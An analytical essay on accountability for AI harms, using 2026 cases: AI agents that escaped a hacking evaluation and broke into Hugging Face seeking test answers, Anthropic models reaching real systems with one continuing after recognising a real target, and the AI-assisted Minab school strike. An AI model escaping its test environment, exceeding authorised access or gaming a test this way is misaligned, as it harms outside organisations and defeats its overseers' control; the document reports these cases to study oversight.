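In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while companies were testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and went to the local police before it knew whose agents they were.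 It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios adds that Meta, like Anthropic, later said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misunderstanding with an outside test partner left a route to the internet open, while the instructions told Claude that there was none. Claude reached real systems and mistook them for part of the exercise. One older model continued even after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. All four incidents the company eventually found happened in tests built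 by that partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

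The table records how each mechanism responded to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Mechanism | Who acted | On what information | Sanction by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers at both companies; OpenAI's safety committee | Logs and transcripts of the tests | None in either company's first account |
| Supervisory | European Commission, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Documents the companies volunteered, then formal requests | None yet |
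| Fiscal | Nobody publicly | None | None |
| Legal | Parties to a lawsuit over Hugging Face | For the court to establish | None yet |
| Market | Investors and customers | The companies' published reports | None visible |
| Peer | Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research | Records of the break-in | None; they cooperated |
| Public reputational | Press, politicians, the UN's scientific panel | The companies' published reports | Embarrassment |

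OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the agents earlier. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The only dismissals at OpenAI publicly connected with the affair are the disputed ones of the three safety researchers.

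Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", a common practice among engineers, who reason that people hide their mistakes if they expect punishment. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but it gives up sanctions to get that information, and accountability needs both.

Alabama's attorney general joined fifteen states in demanding that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). On 24 August he subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face hack (Gold 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny 2026) mentions the Hugging Face lawsuit. Any judgment in that case is probably a long way off.

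Hugging Face had the strongest grievance, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI also let Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. Delangue added a mild rebuke, that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Investors were not put off by Anthropic's incidents, since its record share offering came less than four months after it disclosed them.

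The standard was the weakest condition for accountability. Ordinary law forbids breaking into computers, but no clear rule specified how securely a company had to contain a test like this or when staff had to stop one.

The information was unusually good, but much of it came from the companies themselves. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they might never have found out without its search. A regulator that punished every company for what it reported could easily discourage the next search. It would do better to punish careless testing heavily, honest reporting lightly, and concealment most of all.

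### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation.

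Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude.

People disagree about why the missiles hit a school:

- The Pentagon's investigators blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises that investigation.
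- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.
- President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the Pentagon had finished investigating.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).
- Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any.
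- The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.
- Iran's state broadcaster, in Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), repeated a report that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible.

The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final call. He may well be right, but the software could still be at fault. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the person "in the loop" often comes in only at the end, to review options already shaped by earlier design choices. He is writing about city and state governments, but the point applies at least as well to an officer with a long list of targets. A thousand strikes in a day is more than 40 an hour, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because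 many officers work at once and commanders choose some targets long in advance.

Hierarchical accountability should have been the strongest mechanism here, since the military can discipline its own officers. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that it delayed its review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. As of September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)), and it can hardly punish anyone publicly for a strike it has not admitted.

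Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to check intelligence. These changes may prevent another such strike, but nobody has been held accountable for the first one.

Congress supervises the Pentagon and can demand the findings. Because it also funds the Pentagon, it could withhold money until it gets them, as it did to obtain video of the boat strikes. By late November, Congress had not obtained a public report through either power. In court, the rule that bars negligence claims over combat is an obstacle for the families. The ICC has no jurisdiction because Iran has not accepted it. The UN mission can publish its conclusions but cannot punish anyone.

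Customers and investors could hardly judge Palantir or Anthropic when even Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether his product was involved. Allied governments could cite the UN's finding, but they had as little to withhold as in 2003. Publicity contributed the most, because journalists and the UN mission supplied nearly everything outsiders know.

The law of war requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target, which is a clearer standard than any that applied to the companies' tests. But much less information was available about the Minab strike. Nine months later the public was still relying on leaks, whereas OpenAI published a technical report within about five weeks of admitting its break-in.

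### The mechanism they left out

Keohane's 2003 list included elections, which he and Grant dropped two years later because global institutions do not hold them. Elections matter greatly for a government that holds advanced AI, because they are the main way to remove a head of government who has no superior. Voters have a recognised right to judge, and loss of office is a serious sanction. Voters also choose their own standards, so they can remove a government for a decision that broke no law.

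However, a single vote has to cover prices, wars, hospitals and AI. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that view before the election, but a voter who shared it still had to weigh it against everything else a candidate stood for. President Trump was not on the ballot, and the Constitution bars him from running for a third term, so voters could punish him only through his party.

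The voters also lacked information. Anyone who wanted to judge the government over Minab had to do so without the Pentagon's findings.

Even when information is available, it can come too late. Santoro describes an imaginary city that lets an AI system allocate police patrols and public money. Residents complain to their elected officials once they see the results, but by then the important choices are already built into the system's design. He proposes that elected officials authorise those choices before the city switches the system on.

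AI companies and their products also influenced how Americans voted. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards. Whichever side was right, companies were helping to choose the elected officials who are supposed to regulate them.

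In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting, and 14% of the October answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Claude got about one in three wrong and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. Such errors can do harm even if they favour no party, because a voter who goes to the wrong place on the wrong day may not vote.

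Domestic elections exclude foreigners by design. A country's laws define its electorate, and nobody in Minab had a vote in the United States. American voters could act for them, but few people vote mainly on behalf of strangers abroad. Grant and Keohane write that relying on domestic elections could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic. Citizens of rich countries would gain another way to make governments serve them, sometimes at poorer people's expense.

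### Founders and unreleased models

A founder with a majority of the votes has no recognised accountability holder inside the company. Regulators and courts can judge the company, but any penalty usually falls on it and leaves the founder in charge.

The best reply is that the law can reach a founder without touching his shares. Since 2016 British financial regulators have been able to fine or ban senior bank managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job, which shows how cautiously regulators use such powers. Still, an AI regulator with similar powers could hold a founder personally responsible for a reckless decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping records of decisions, which would give the regulator the evidence.

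There is no agreed **standard** for judging models that a company uses only internally, and outsiders lack **information** about them. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers could not penalize OpenAI by refusing to buy it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model.

Existing checks narrow this gap but don't close it. Ordinary law covers harm outside the laboratory whether or not the model was on sale, but it applies only once a model has hurt somebody. METR now works inside Anthropic, and California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, though the companies write those assessments themselves.

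### Secret programmes and foreigners

Secret state programmes fail first on **information**, because most legislators never hear of them, and the other conditions are then of little use.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a few legislators do hear of secret programmes. Intelligence committees receive classified briefings and can object in private without revealing anything to an enemy. Members of the Senate's intelligence committee knew that America was collecting its citizens' phone records in bulk, and in 2011 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law. He could not explain, because the facts were classified. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked them in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. So briefing a committee gives information to people who may be unable to use it. Governments would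 help the rest of the legislature by disclosing that a programme exists, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

A great power does not recognise the foreigners it harms as **accountability holders**, and they can seldom impose a **sanction** that would hurt it. The Iranian families had a very different grievance from the allies who lost access to Anthropic's models, but neither group had a body that could hold the US government to account.

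Foreigners sometimes win a hearing when their own governments have something to bargain with. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. Two years later the US government created a review court to hear their complaints. The remedy is weak, since the attorney general appoints the judges and the court does not tell people whether they were spied on. Still, a great power agreed to let foreigners complain about its secret conduct because American companies needed the data. A poor country without such a market could not have got the same terms.

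Some allies could bargain over AI too. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Refusing to sell these machines would be a negotiation constraint, but the conditions for continued sales could include a tribunal for foreigners whom American AI systems have harmed.

### Harm that cannot be undone

There is no usable sanction for irreversible harm, even if the accountability holder, the standard and the information are all in place. A court cannot compensate the dead, and a regulator cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. A bad enough disaster might also leave nobody alive to impose a sanction.

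Grant and Keohane rely on deterrence, but fear of punishment does little to restrain someone who sincerely believes the disaster won't happen. It also adds little when the catastrophe would kill the decision-maker too, since fear of death should already deter them more than any fine.

A better answer is to punish the risk instead of the harm. The police fine drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anybody. In the same way, a regulator could penalise a company for testing hacking agents in a leaky environment, or for ignoring an alarm, even if the agents did no lasting damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that reviews should judge the decision and not its outcome.

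The 2026 incidents were an opportunity to begin after unusually little harm. Booth notes that the immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The UN's scientific panel warned in September that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable ones.

Penalties for near misses work only if dangerous conduct causes near misses before it causes a disaster, and if somebody notices them. Just Security's article argues that AI needs an oversight body that can anticipate risks, because one that acts only after harm is too slow. Even such a body may not be enough for an irreversible decision, such as releasing the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic, without a check beforehand.
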